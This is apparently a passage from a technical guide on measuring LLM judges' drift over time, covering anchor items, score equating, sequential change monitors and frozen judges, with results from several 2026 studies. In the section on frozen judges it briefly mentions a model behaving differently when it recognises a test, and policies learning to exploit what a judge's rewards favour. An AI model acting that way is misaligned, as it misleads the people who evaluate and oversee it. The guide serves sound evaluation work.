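Every week, Kong and colleagues check Netflix's judges against new human ratings. They sample about 300 explanations, with fixed proportions that the judge approved at once, approved after revision, or permanently rejected. They favour new titles, where problems are likely to appear first. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority vote is the label. The team then scores the judge and each rater against that label, and an alert goes off if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater.

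No alert occurred during a five-week trial, but this is weak evidence that the judge stayed the same. With 300 different items each week, a judge that starts at 75% agreement has to fall by about 10 points before comparing two weeks will reliably detect the drop. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate because it comes from only three raters. If they score 95%, 90% and 82%, the judge can drop to 76%, six points below the lowest rater, without an alert. Reading the explanations was at least as useful as the statistics. Reviewers found comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures, and explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing.

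The team then adds the weekly items to the data it uses to tune the judges, so the items are held out only until that point. For a long-term comparison, a developer would have to keep part of each sample out of the tuning data.

The safest way to renew a set is to keep some of the old pairs when adding new ones. Suppose the set has 1,000 pairs. The developer keeps 500, chosen at random within each category, retires the rest, and adds 500 new pairs with recent prompts and answers from current models. One group of raters then labels the old and new pairs in a single round, mixed together and under the same guide. The developer keeps the original labels for the old pairs alongside the new ones, because a difference between the two may mean that the raters or their standards have changed. The old and new judges then both score all 1,000 pairs.

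Suppose a judge scored 75% last year. This year, with fresh labels on every pair, it scores 74% on the kept pairs and 68% on the new ones. Someone who saw only the 75% and the 68% would conclude that the judge had become 7 points worse. But the 6-point gap between the kept and new pairs suggests that about 6 of those 7 points arise because the new pairs are harder for this judge. This estimate is rough, since with 500 pairs in each group its margin of error is nearly 6 points. It also applies only to this judge, because a harder set doesn't lower every judge's score equally, as the uneven drops between the two versions of RewardBench show. Both judges therefore have to score both groups, and putting their scores on one scale takes further work.

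On a chart, last year's line should continue with only the kept pairs, and the new pairs should start a second line. Joining the two lines without an overlap would make any difference in difficulty between the old and new pairs look like drift. If nobody kept the old pairs, it is better to leave a gap between the lines.

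## Detecting and correcting a change of judge

To continue a series of scores under a new judge, a developer has to measure how much the new judge's scores differ from the old one's on the same answers and correct for the difference, which can be large.

### How much scores move

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured these differences on school essays. Twelve judges from four providers scored 2,377 essays, at least three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 came from ASAP, a collection of English essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data.

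The panel included five pairs of an older and a newer judge from the same company. In every pair, the average ENEM score shifted by more than chance could explain. Weighted kappa, in the last column, measures agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
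|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

Correlation hardly changes in any row, because adding a constant to every score does not affect it. Across all 12 judges it stayed between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, a difference of 219 points. Human raters can be much closer in severity. On the English essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast,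 but the standard deviation of severity, a fairer measure, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

Several of the pre-registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli had predicted that version changes would shift severity but leave weighted kappa practically unchanged, which would have made the shifts hard to notice. Kappa clearly moved in four of the five pairs, and the Llama result was inconclusive. A developer who tracks kappa would therefore often have some warning, but couldn't tell from kappa whether the new judge is stricter or more lenient.

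Another prediction was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with people. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a kappa difference of 0.029, and a swap had to exceed 0.107 to be convincing. The test couldn't have detected smaller reversals, so some may exist. Even with three scores averaged, the judges were less accurate than a second trained rater on three of the four sets of English essays.

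The shifts went in both directions, even within one company, so a developer can't reuse the correction from the last upgrade or assume that newer judges are stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) also reports shifts in both directions among judges that scored machine learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 scored proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, while Qwen 3.6 scored them 0.33 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did.

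Some upgrades seem to change little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on three sets of labelled answer pairs. No upgrade changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine tests found a significant difference. This is reassuring for pairwise choices but not for scores, because a judge that shifted all its scores by the same amount would still prefer the same answer in each pair.

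### Knowing which judge is running

A developer has to notice a change before correcting for it, and the first step is to record exactly what produced each score, including the dated model version, the full prompt and rubric, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is), and the code that extracts a score from the judge's reply. Changing the rubric alone can matter as much as changing the model. When Sunkavalli's judges gave ENEM essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges' severity shifted by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

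The code that extracts verdicts from a judge's replies is easy to overlook. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated which answer was better, and a small Qwen judge's accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But when the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't save the original replies. The team therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They now recommend reporting how many replies the program could read and what it did with the rest.

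Model names can mislead too. A commenter on *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, pointed out that gpt-4-turbo was an alias for the dated version gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. A provider can redirect an alias to another model, and the developer's code will keep running without an error.

An identity check tests whether the judge is still the same. One kind compares a fingerprint of the judge's recorded settings with a fingerprint of its current ones. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) shows that this kind detects changes only in the components it records. When the researchers changed the temperature or inserted an instruction through the chat template, neither of which was recorded, 33% to 78% of outputs changed but the check passed every time. It failed every time they reworded the system prompt or made a minor software update, even though every decision stayed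 the same.

The other kind of check compares a judge's behaviour over time. Sunkavalli had each judge score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end, all at temperature 0, the least random setting. This can reveal an unannounced change. Some judges give slightly different scores on a rerun even at temperature 0, so the comparison has to be based on a shift in the scores as a whole. Twelve essays are enough to detect a large change, but detecting a small one requires a larger set.

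In Sunkavalli's study, all 12 of the check's requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were refused because the provider had restricted it as a legacy model partway through. Its Portuguese scores were already complete, but it never scored the English essays.

Withdrawals like this are routine. OpenAI lists each of its models as active, deprecated (still usable, with a retirement date) or shut down. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* that it would shut down the snapshot computer-use-preview-2025-03-11 on 23 July. A developer who uses a commercial judge should therefore have it score the anchor items while it is still available and keep every score. The developer can then compare a new judge's scores on the same items with the old ones, even after the old judge is gone.

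### Re-scoring anchor items on a schedule

Anchor items are answers with frozen human labels. A developer can draw them from a held-out set like that in the previous section. If the judge scores on a scale, the labels have to be ratings instead of choices between two answers. Each new judge scores all the anchor items, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals in case its provider has changed it.

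The developer uses a paired test, subtracting the old score from the new one for each anchor item and testing whether the average difference is zero. Because both judges score the same items, the test needs only a small set of them. Sunkavalli simulated such checks with the essay scores, averaging three scores per essay. Twenty essays were enough to catch four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of checks. Tracking weighted kappa instead was less efficient, catching the 133-point Sonnet shift only 77% of the time with 20 essays.

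The fifth change, the 19-point shift between Opus versions, took about 100 essays to catch reliably. The sample-size formula from the previous section explains why. If individual essays' score changes have a standard deviation of 47 points, the smallest in the study, an 80% chance of detecting a 19-point shift requires

n = 7.85 × 47² / 19² ≈ 48 essays.

If the standard deviation is 104 points, the largest in the study, it requires about 235. A developer should therefore first decide how small a shift would matter. If model generations usually differ by 15 points, a judge check that can detect only shifts of 50 points or more is not much use.

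The anchor items should range from poor to excellent. Zhang and Yang used 48 proposals: 12 known to be sound, 12 known to be flawed and 24 ordinary ones. They estimate that about 24 are enough for a judge that is working normally, if the set deliberately includes both sound and flawed items. When they drew eight items without regard to quality, 62% of the draws couldn't show whether the new judge still separated good work from bad.

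### Putting the scores on one scale

If the anchor items show a shift, the next step is equating, which converts the new judge's scores to a reference scale. The usual linear formula is

s′ = m_ref + (d_ref / d_new) × (s − m_new),

where s is the new judge's score for an answer and s′ is the converted score. On the anchor items, m_new and d_new are the mean and standard deviation of the new judge's scores, and m_ref and d_ref are those of the reference scores. A simpler version sets the ratio of standard deviations to 1 and so corrects only the offset.

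Suppose the old judge is the reference and averages 600 on the anchor items, while the new judge averages 467. Correcting for the 133-point offset turns a score of 500 from the new judge into 633. If the new judge's scores also vary less, with a standard deviation of 120 compared with the old judge's 150, the full formula gives 600 + (150/120) × 33, or about 641.

The reference can be either the old judge's scores or the human labels. Converting to the old judge's scale keeps a chart continuous but preserves any offset the old judge had. Converting each judge's scores to the human scale corrects both judges' offsets, so it is the better choice for measuring whether models serve people better.

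Sunkavalli tested the second approach after the pre-registered part of the study, so the results are exploratory. If Sonnet 4.5 scored a group of essays one year and Sonnet 4.6 scored equally good essays the next, the average would appear to fall by 133 points. Anchoring each version to 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. In 95% of cases, though, a single calibration was off by up to about 13 points. Even after such a correction, a 10-point difference between two model generations scored by different judges is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

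Individual scores improved much less. The judges' typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human score) was 191 points before correction. Correcting the offset with 100 anchor essays reduced it to 160, and linear equating reduced it to 154, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Even 10 anchor essays reduced the error to 167. A more flexible method, which matches the whole distribution of scores, did worse, at 178, because it fitted the quirks of the anchor essays.

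Most of the remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, including some noise in the human scores, and shifting or stretching the scale cannot remove it. This error matters when scores are used to make decisions. With a pass mark of 600, the judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

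The offset can also depend on an answer's quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges became more severe, relative to people, as the essays got better. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth mostly showed the reverse. Correcting for the average offset on the first two sets would still leave strong essays scored too low and weak ones too high. A developer who used such a judge to compare model generations would underestimate their improvement.

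A chart should mark where the judge changed, show the equated scores on one side of the break, and give the size of the equating error next to it. The developer should keep the original scores, because a better set of anchor items may later lead to a different correction.

### Changes that equating can't repair

Linear equating assumes that the new judge ranks answers much as the old one did. Zhang and Yang distinguish this case from two others, in which the new judge ranks answers differently or no longer tells them apart.

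Mistral Small 3.2 had largely stopped distinguishing between proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score, whereas its predecessor had used more of the scale. The average shift of 0.45 standard deviations doesn't show this. Reading the judge's explanations wouldn't have revealed it either, because they were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, the model still found fewer in sound proposals than in flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the problem didn't appear when the model reviewed code. The failure was therefore specific to one combination of model, prompt and task, so a developer would have to test the combination they use.

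Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge changed the ranking of proposals. On average, the new judge was 0.11 standard deviations stricter, which could have been chance, but it was 0.80 stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. The two versions' rankings correlated at 0.51, while each version's rankings correlated with those from its own rerun at 0.70 or more. No function of the old score can reproduce the new scores of two proposals that the old judge scored the same and the new judge scored differently.

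The new ranking may well be better. Of the six judges that Zhang and Yang compared, Gemma 4 agreed best with the human reviewers' ratings. Forcing its scores onto Gemma 3's scale would have hidden part of that improvement. A developer who has kept the answers from earlier model generations, as well as their scores, can have the new judge re-score them so that one judge has scored the entire series.

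Zhang and Yang propose a test to run before the new judge scores anything important. It uses about 200 calls on the anchor items to check three things in order.

1. Has the judge stopped distinguishing between answers? If more than half of the scores are identical, or if sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, the developer should not use it.
2. Has the ranking changed? If the old and new judges' rankings agree less well than each judge's agree with its own rerun, the developer should re-score the old answers or keep the old judge.
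3. Has only the scale moved? If more than 10% of the items now fall on the other side of a pass mark, equating is worthwhile.

The team set these thresholds by convention after seeing some of the data. The test later gave sensible diagnoses for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and for two DeepSeek models, but five changes of judge are little evidence. In the GPT case, equating reduced pass/fail disagreements from 33% to 19%.

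Poorly chosen anchor items can make equating harmful. Gemma 3 scored all its anchor items between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate the ratio in the linear formula. Zhang and Yang's fit on 24 of these items multiplied scores by 2.5 and increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. The fit for Qwen also failed, even though its anchor items covered a wide range. When the team instead drew 80 items at random from the ordinary proposals, the correction typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's.

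This probably explains why equating worked so much better for Sunkavalli, who drew the anchor essays from the same collection as the essays whose scores needed correcting. But even a line fitted to all of Zhang and Yang's ordinary proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in individual score changes.

### Monitoring between scheduled checks

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a developer tests an unchanged judge once a month with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Testing after every answer makes a false alarm far more likely. Li's method for detecting a changed judge lets the developer check at any time while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

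The method runs two monitors side by side. The main monitor watches the judge's scores for new answers and raises an alarm if quality seems to fall. The second mixes anchor items into the stream, for example one after every five new answers, and watches how the judge's scores for them compare with the human labels. For each re-scored anchor item it calculates a rescaled gap,

g = (s − h + 1) / 2,

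where s is the judge's score and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1. The gap is 0.5 when the two agree and higher when the judge is more generous. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores every anchor item, and the average gap becomes the baseline, q. A judge that has always been lenient therefore has a baseline above 0.5, and only a departure from that baseline counts as evidence of change.

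The monitor accumulates evidence like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each re-scored anchor item multiplies the gambler's money by

e = 1 + λ(q − g),

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler has to choose λ before seeing the score, and a cap on λ ensures that the money can't go below zero. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using g − q instead. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so each bet is fair and neither gambler expects to gain. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to be below q, and the first gambler's money grows by compounding.

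A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 says that in a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the game lasts. This is why the developer can look at the total after every item. With R separate rating criteria there are 2R gamblers, one for each criterion and direction. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm below α, the monitor waits until one of them reaches

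2R / α.

Li uses five criteria and an α of 0.1, which gives a threshold of 100. With two criteria it would be 40.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that the threshold is 40, the bet is always 1, and the judge's scores drop by exactly 0.10 on every anchor item. The rescaled gap falls by half as much, 0.05, so each item multiplies the money by 1.05. Reaching 40 takes ln 40 / ln 1.05 = 75.6, or 76 anchor items. A drop half as large would take 150 items to detect. A bet of 2 would detect the 0.10 drop in 39 items, but larger bets also lose more when scores fluctuate. If the gaps between the judge's scores and the human labels have a standard deviation of 0.3, a bet of 1 needs close to 100 items on average to detect the 0.10 drop. Li's monitor therefore adjusts the bet based on the gaps it has recorded so far.

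A stricter judge also lowers the scores for new answers, so it may trigger the main monitor first. Li handles this with a guard window of W items. If the main monitor raises an alarm at item 600 and W is 300, the system waits until item 900 before attributing the alarm to the product. If the anchor monitor has also raised an alarm by then, the system concludes that the judge changed. It reaches the same conclusion if only the anchor monitor raises an alarm, and it reports no change if neither does.

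When the judge and the product both change, the rule attributes the shift in scores to the judge, because the scores can't be trusted until someone has recalibrated the judge. A developer who stops investigating at that point could miss a real decline in the product.

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings on five criteria. Each simulated stream had 1,200 answers, and the judge changed after the first 300. In the first test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shifted average scores by at most 0.07. With 200 anchor items and one re-scoring for every five answers, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 answers, or about 100 re-scorings. With 50 anchor items and one re-scoring for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

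The method did not identify the product as the cause in any of the 60 runs, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. In a harder test, Li told the original judge to be stricter, which lowered scores on four of the five criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300, and in 91 with a window of 50. In half of these runs the product had declined too, and identifying the judge as the cause still counted as correct.

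A common alternative is to repeat a z-test on the most recent scores after each anchor item. This raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with about 3% for Li's monitor. A more careful classical method also kept false alarms low, at 8%, but detected the Gemini change only 8% of the time.

On TL;DR, a set of human-rated summaries, Li's monitor detected the Gemini change in 50 of 60 runs and correctly attributed the stricter prompt in all 120. The repeated z-test raised false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams. However, all the runs draw on stored scores from the same two changes of judge, so they show the method's reliability only for those changes.

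The anchor monitor must keep up with the main one. In another test, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and used the smaller, slower set of anchor items with a guard window of 50. The main monitor reacted so much sooner than the anchor monitor that the system attributed the drop to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A longer guard window reduces these errors at little extra cost, but delays the response when the product has declined.

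### What anchor items miss

A judge can change without moving the scores on fixed anchor items, even though Li proves that only the judge can move them. Like the held-out pairs, anchor items contain only old answers, so they can miss a judge's errors on new kinds of answer. The shift on the anchor items can also differ from the shift elsewhere. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, Zhang and Yang measured a shift of 0.45 standard deviations on the anchor items and 0.73 on the wider set of proposals. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchor items, at 0.30 compared with 0.11.

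A judge that becomes stricter on medical questions and more lenient on creative writing may give the same average score as before, because the two changes cancel. Li's monitor pools all topics because separate monitors would each have fewer anchor items and a higher threshold. Pooling makes it weaker at detecting a change in one topic. Scheduled checks can report the shift for each topic if they use enough items.

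Anchor items also stop working if the judge has trained on them. Suppose a new judge is 0.10 more lenient than the old one on fresh answers but has memorised the human ratings of the anchor items. It may reproduce those ratings, and the check will then show better agreement with people instead of greater leniency. Equating with these items would leave the extra leniency in every new score.

A judge's familiarity with test material changes between versions. Zhang and Yang's proposals came from conference papers, and Qwen 3.6 correctly identified 29% of them, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The score change between versions was 0.155 standard deviations larger on the proposals the new judge recognised. Those proposals also came from older and better papers, so recognition may not have caused the larger change, and recognising a paper doesn't prove that the judge trained on it.

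Sunkavalli tested judges for memorisation by giving them the first 150 words of an essay and checking whether they could continue it word for word. None of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection showed signs of it. But Sunkavalli considers the test weak, and a judge could have learned an essay's score without being able to recite the essay. Private anchor items are safer, especially if the developer keeps some in reserve and has each new judge score them only once.

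## Using an old judge, kept unchanged, as a ruler

Instead of correcting for each new judge, a developer can keep an old one and have it score every generation. The judge applies one rule to old and new answers, so a change in its scores can't come from a change in its own standard. In the earlier notation, judge j's scores for generations 1 and 2 differ by

S(2, j) − S(1, j) = [Q_t(2) − Q_t(1)] + [O_j(2) − O_j(1)] + noise.

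If the judge is 10 points too lenient on both generations, its errors cancel when their scores are compared. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that a judge used to detect change need not be more capable than the model it scores, as long as its mistakes stay the same. That holds only for mistakes that affect both generations equally. A frozen judge that favours confident wording, for example, will still overrate a generation that uses more of it. The paper also notes that the judge will miss any change within its blind spots, and that a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A developer should also keep the old judge out of training, because models trained on its rewards learn to produce what it favours, and the difference between its errors on old and new models then grows with each generation.

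### What counts as unchanged

The judge's weights, prompt and settings all have to stay the same. A developer who downloads an open-weight model controls all three. Zhang and Yang, for example, recorded a revision hash, which identifies one exact version of the files, for each of their open-weight judges. They also released the random seeds for every call.

A provider's API address doesn't guarantee an unchanged judge, even if it includes a version date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that the provider may change its software or hardware, or modify the model to block new jailbreaks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that companies hosting other developers' open-weight models have an incentive to substitute smaller or compressed versions, which cost less to run. The hidden system prompt can change too. *Token-Efficient Change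 Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified one.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) shows how hard such changes are to notice. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Most of this extra difference probably comes from the order of the actions rather than from drift, since the order changed every day but was the same for both runs within a day. Over the next 24 days, the gap grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's.

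Three changes in the services stood out from this background. When Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat product, the chatbot's average confidence in its scores for the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores moved closer to zero. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and gave lower scores to a set of hypothetical reforms on exactly the six days when it consistently reported a later knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 5 gave many more scores of zero on five days in the week before the release of Opus 5.5, with no sign of a change in the interface or in its answers about itself. Vasilyev used consumer chat interfaces, which add their own routing and instructions, so a developer who calls a dated model through an API probably faces fewer such changes.

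Developers can monitor a judge's API endpoint for changes to the model behind it. One method tracks the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* works without them by searching for prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, and demonstrates the method on 131 endpoints. Monitoring can reveal that the judge has changed, but it can't restore the old version, and it doesn't help when a provider retires the judge.

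A hosted model can still serve as a ruler if the developer has it score the answers from every generation within a few days or weeks. For a series that will continue for years, the developer needs stored weights.

### How much an unchanged judge varies

Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on a rerun. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 maths and coding prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard. The answers stayed the same, and the judge was a date-stamped version run at temperature 0 that judged each pair in both orders. Three runs on the same day gave one model total scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But between two runs, an average of 21.2% of prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss.

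The total moved by only about a point because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from a win for one model to a win for the other. Close verdicts were the least stable, with 43.4% of outcomes changing where a separate run had produced an exact tie, compared with about 5% where the verdict had been clearest.

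Other judges vary less. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four hosted judges ten times at temperature 0, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts differed from one run to another, depending on the judge and benchmark. Yorke's figure is higher partly because the two models were almost evenly matched, which produces many close calls. The output format also seems to matter, since only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun when Yorke's prompts asked for a verdict without reasoning. But under the benchmark's usual criteria, dropping the reasoning and some related instructions also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered the total by about 4 points. A developer who makes this change to get steadier verdicts has therefore changed the measurement and has to re-score the earlier generations.

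Neither study establishes why the verdicts vary. One likely reason is that hosted services process many users' requests together, which can slightly change the arithmetic. Yorke cites Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), who found no variation at temperature 0 when open-weight judges ran locally, which is another reason to store the weights.

This noise limits how small a difference the ruler can detect. Yorke's three totals have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85. Two generations scored once each would have to differ by about 1.7 points before rerun noise became an unlikely explanation. Averaging five runs per generation would lower this to about 0.75 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and rerunning the judge doesn't reduce the error from using a limited set of prompts.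 In Ayyagari's data, that error was the main reason neighbouring models on a leaderboard were hard to tell apart.

### Using the ruler on people

A fixed judge can also help show whether the human standard has moved. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, asked whether reviewers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, had stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary. The study covers 32,638 papers submitted from 2018 to 2025 and their 124,615 human reviews. People reviewed each year's papers at the time, so their standard could change from year to year. Zheng used 81,850 machine reviews of ICLR papers as the fixed judge. Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) had generated these reviews between February and April 2025 for the dataset *Gen-Review*.

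Zheng measured elaborate vocabulary by counting the syllables in long, non-technical words in each paper's abstract, relative to the abstract's length. The average of this measure rose by about a third over the period, with the largest jump in 2024, the first year in which authors could have used ChatGPT. If elaborate abstracts stopped getting better scores, the reviewers' taste might have changed, but so might the kind of paper that has an elaborate abstract. Zheng separates the two explanations with a method called difference-in-differences:

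1. Within each year, convert the scores and text features to standard deviations from that year's average. A general shift towards harsher scores then has no effect.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the score from four features of the abstract: elaborate vocabulary, technical jargon, variation in sentence length, and total length. The coefficient on elaborate vocabulary is its *weight*. A weight of 0.10 means that when the other features are equal, an abstract with one standard deviation more elaborate vocabulary scores 0.10 standard deviations higher. Do this separately for the human and machine scores.
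3. Work out how each weight changed over the years. The human weight may change because of the papers or the reviewers, but the machine's can change only because of the papers.
4. Subtract the machine's change from the human change. What remains is the estimated change in the reviewers' preference.

| Year | Human weight on elaborate vocabulary | Machine weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 |
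| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 |

From 2018 to 2025, the human weight fell by 0.157 and the machine's rose by 0.002, a difference of 0.159. This comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the 2018 figure comes from fewer than a thousand papers and has a standard error of 0.039. In Zheng's main test, which fits a trend to all eight years, the human weight fell by 0.010 a year relative to the machine's (90% interval 0.004 to 0.016), or about 0.07 over the seven years.

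Zheng tested whether all the human weights were shrinking for some unrelated reason, such as a change in the pool of reviewers, by running the same analysis on forty lists of random, moderately common words. Their trends averaged −0.0005 a year, and 90% of them lay between −0.0054 and +0.0051. The trend for elaborate vocabulary was −0.0097 in this version of the analysis, outside the range of all forty. The human weight on varied sentence length also did not decline, so the shrinkage was not general.

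The subtraction works only if a change in the papers shifts both sets of weights by the same amount, which the design can't guarantee. Zheng requires only that they shift in the same direction. Suppose a change in the papers lowered the human weight by 0.10 and the machine's by 0.02. The subtraction would then show a fall of 0.08 in the reviewers' preference, even if their standard hadn't moved. This could happen if researchers with weak papers started using chatbots to polish their abstracts, and human reviewers noticed the weaknesses more often than the machine did. The random word lists wouldn't reveal this, because polishing adds elaborate words in particular. The timing is some evidence against this explanation, since the human weight was already close to zero in 2023, for papers written before ChatGPT's release. But it had also been close to zero in 2020, so a single year isn't conclusive.

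The machine rater may also have changed. Demetrio and colleagues used ChatPDF, a commercial service that, according to its documentation, sent their requests to models in the GPT-4o family. They report that the service didn't change during those months, but they had no stored weights to check. If it had switched models midway, and the older papers had gone first, the switch would look like a trend across years. The models may also have seen the older papers' public reviews in training. Zheng describes the machine reviews as coming from one prompt, whereas Demetrio and colleagues used three for each paper: one neutral, one asking for a positive review and one asking for a negative review. This needn't create a false trend, because the three types are about equally common in every year.

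The machine was a poor reviewer. Only 35 of about 27,000 neutral reviews rated a paper below the acceptance threshold. The method can still work if the machine was equally poor in every year.

The study covers one conference and one machine rater. It measures vocabulary only in the abstracts, although the machine read the full papers. Zheng found no usable source of full texts, because the collections that were large enough contained too many accepted papers. The abstracts also had to be corrected, because the public versions included changes authors had made after review. Among the papers Zheng checked, the share with a revised abstract rose from 12% in 2018 to 72% in 2021. Developers can avoid this problem by saving every answer exactly as the raters saw it.

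### Checking what a judge rewards

If Zheng's interpretation is right, comparison with the fixed judge showed that people's preferences had changed, which also means the judge no longer represented them. In the combined data for 2023 to 2025, the judge's weight on elaborate vocabulary was still 0.072, compared with 0.001 for the human reviewers. The reviewers gave a weight of 0.040 to varied sentence length, which had no weight in the judge's scores.

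The judge's agreement with people didn't look unusual. Its scores correlated at 0.245 with the human scores, and Zheng cites about 0.34 for agreement between human reviewers of journal papers, though on a slightly different measure. Correlation could hardly have revealed the problem, because the four text features together explained no more than 2% of the variation in either set of scores in any year. For the same reason, the difference in weights matters little for a single paper, but it matters more in training, where a policy can add the rewarded feature to every answer.

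Checking the judge against old human labels wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Li acknowledges that a growing gap between a judge and its anchor labels is weaker evidence that the judge has changed if the human standard has moved. In this case there might have been no gap, since neither the judge nor the old labels had changed.

A developer should therefore report what a judge rewards as well as how often it agrees with people. The first two of Zheng's steps are enough for this. The developer measures some features of the answers, then fits one regression to the judge's scores and another to recent human ratings of the same answers. A clear difference between the weights shows where the judge and people disagree. For judges that pick the better of two answers, *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses a logistic regression to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its readings of 87 attributes.

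With that many attributes, some weights will differ by chance. *JudgeProfile* therefore estimates the weights separately on two halves of the data and calculates the correlation r between them. The reliability of the weights from the full data is about 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.75. The paper also simulates 19 judges with identical weights to see how much their estimated weights would differ by chance alone.

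Estimating the judge's weights is cheap, because it can score thousands of answers. Human weights cost far more. To detect a change of 0.07 in one human weight between two periods, the earlier sample-size formula gives roughly

n = 7.85 × 2 / 0.07² ≈ 3,200

rated answers in each period. The 2 is there because each period contributes a variance of about 1 on the standardised scale. At that price, most developers could follow only a few features that they already have reason to suspect, such as length or flattery.

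They also have to check that each feature measures what its name suggests. Zheng withdrew seven findings after further tests. One was that numbers in an abstract helped a paper, but the program had been counting the digits in names such as GPT-4o. Another was that reviewers penalised promotional language, but about 72% of the matches for the "promotional" words were standard vocabulary. Zheng now reads the twenty most frequent matches for any word list, in context, before using it.

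## Keeping a panel of human raters comparable over time

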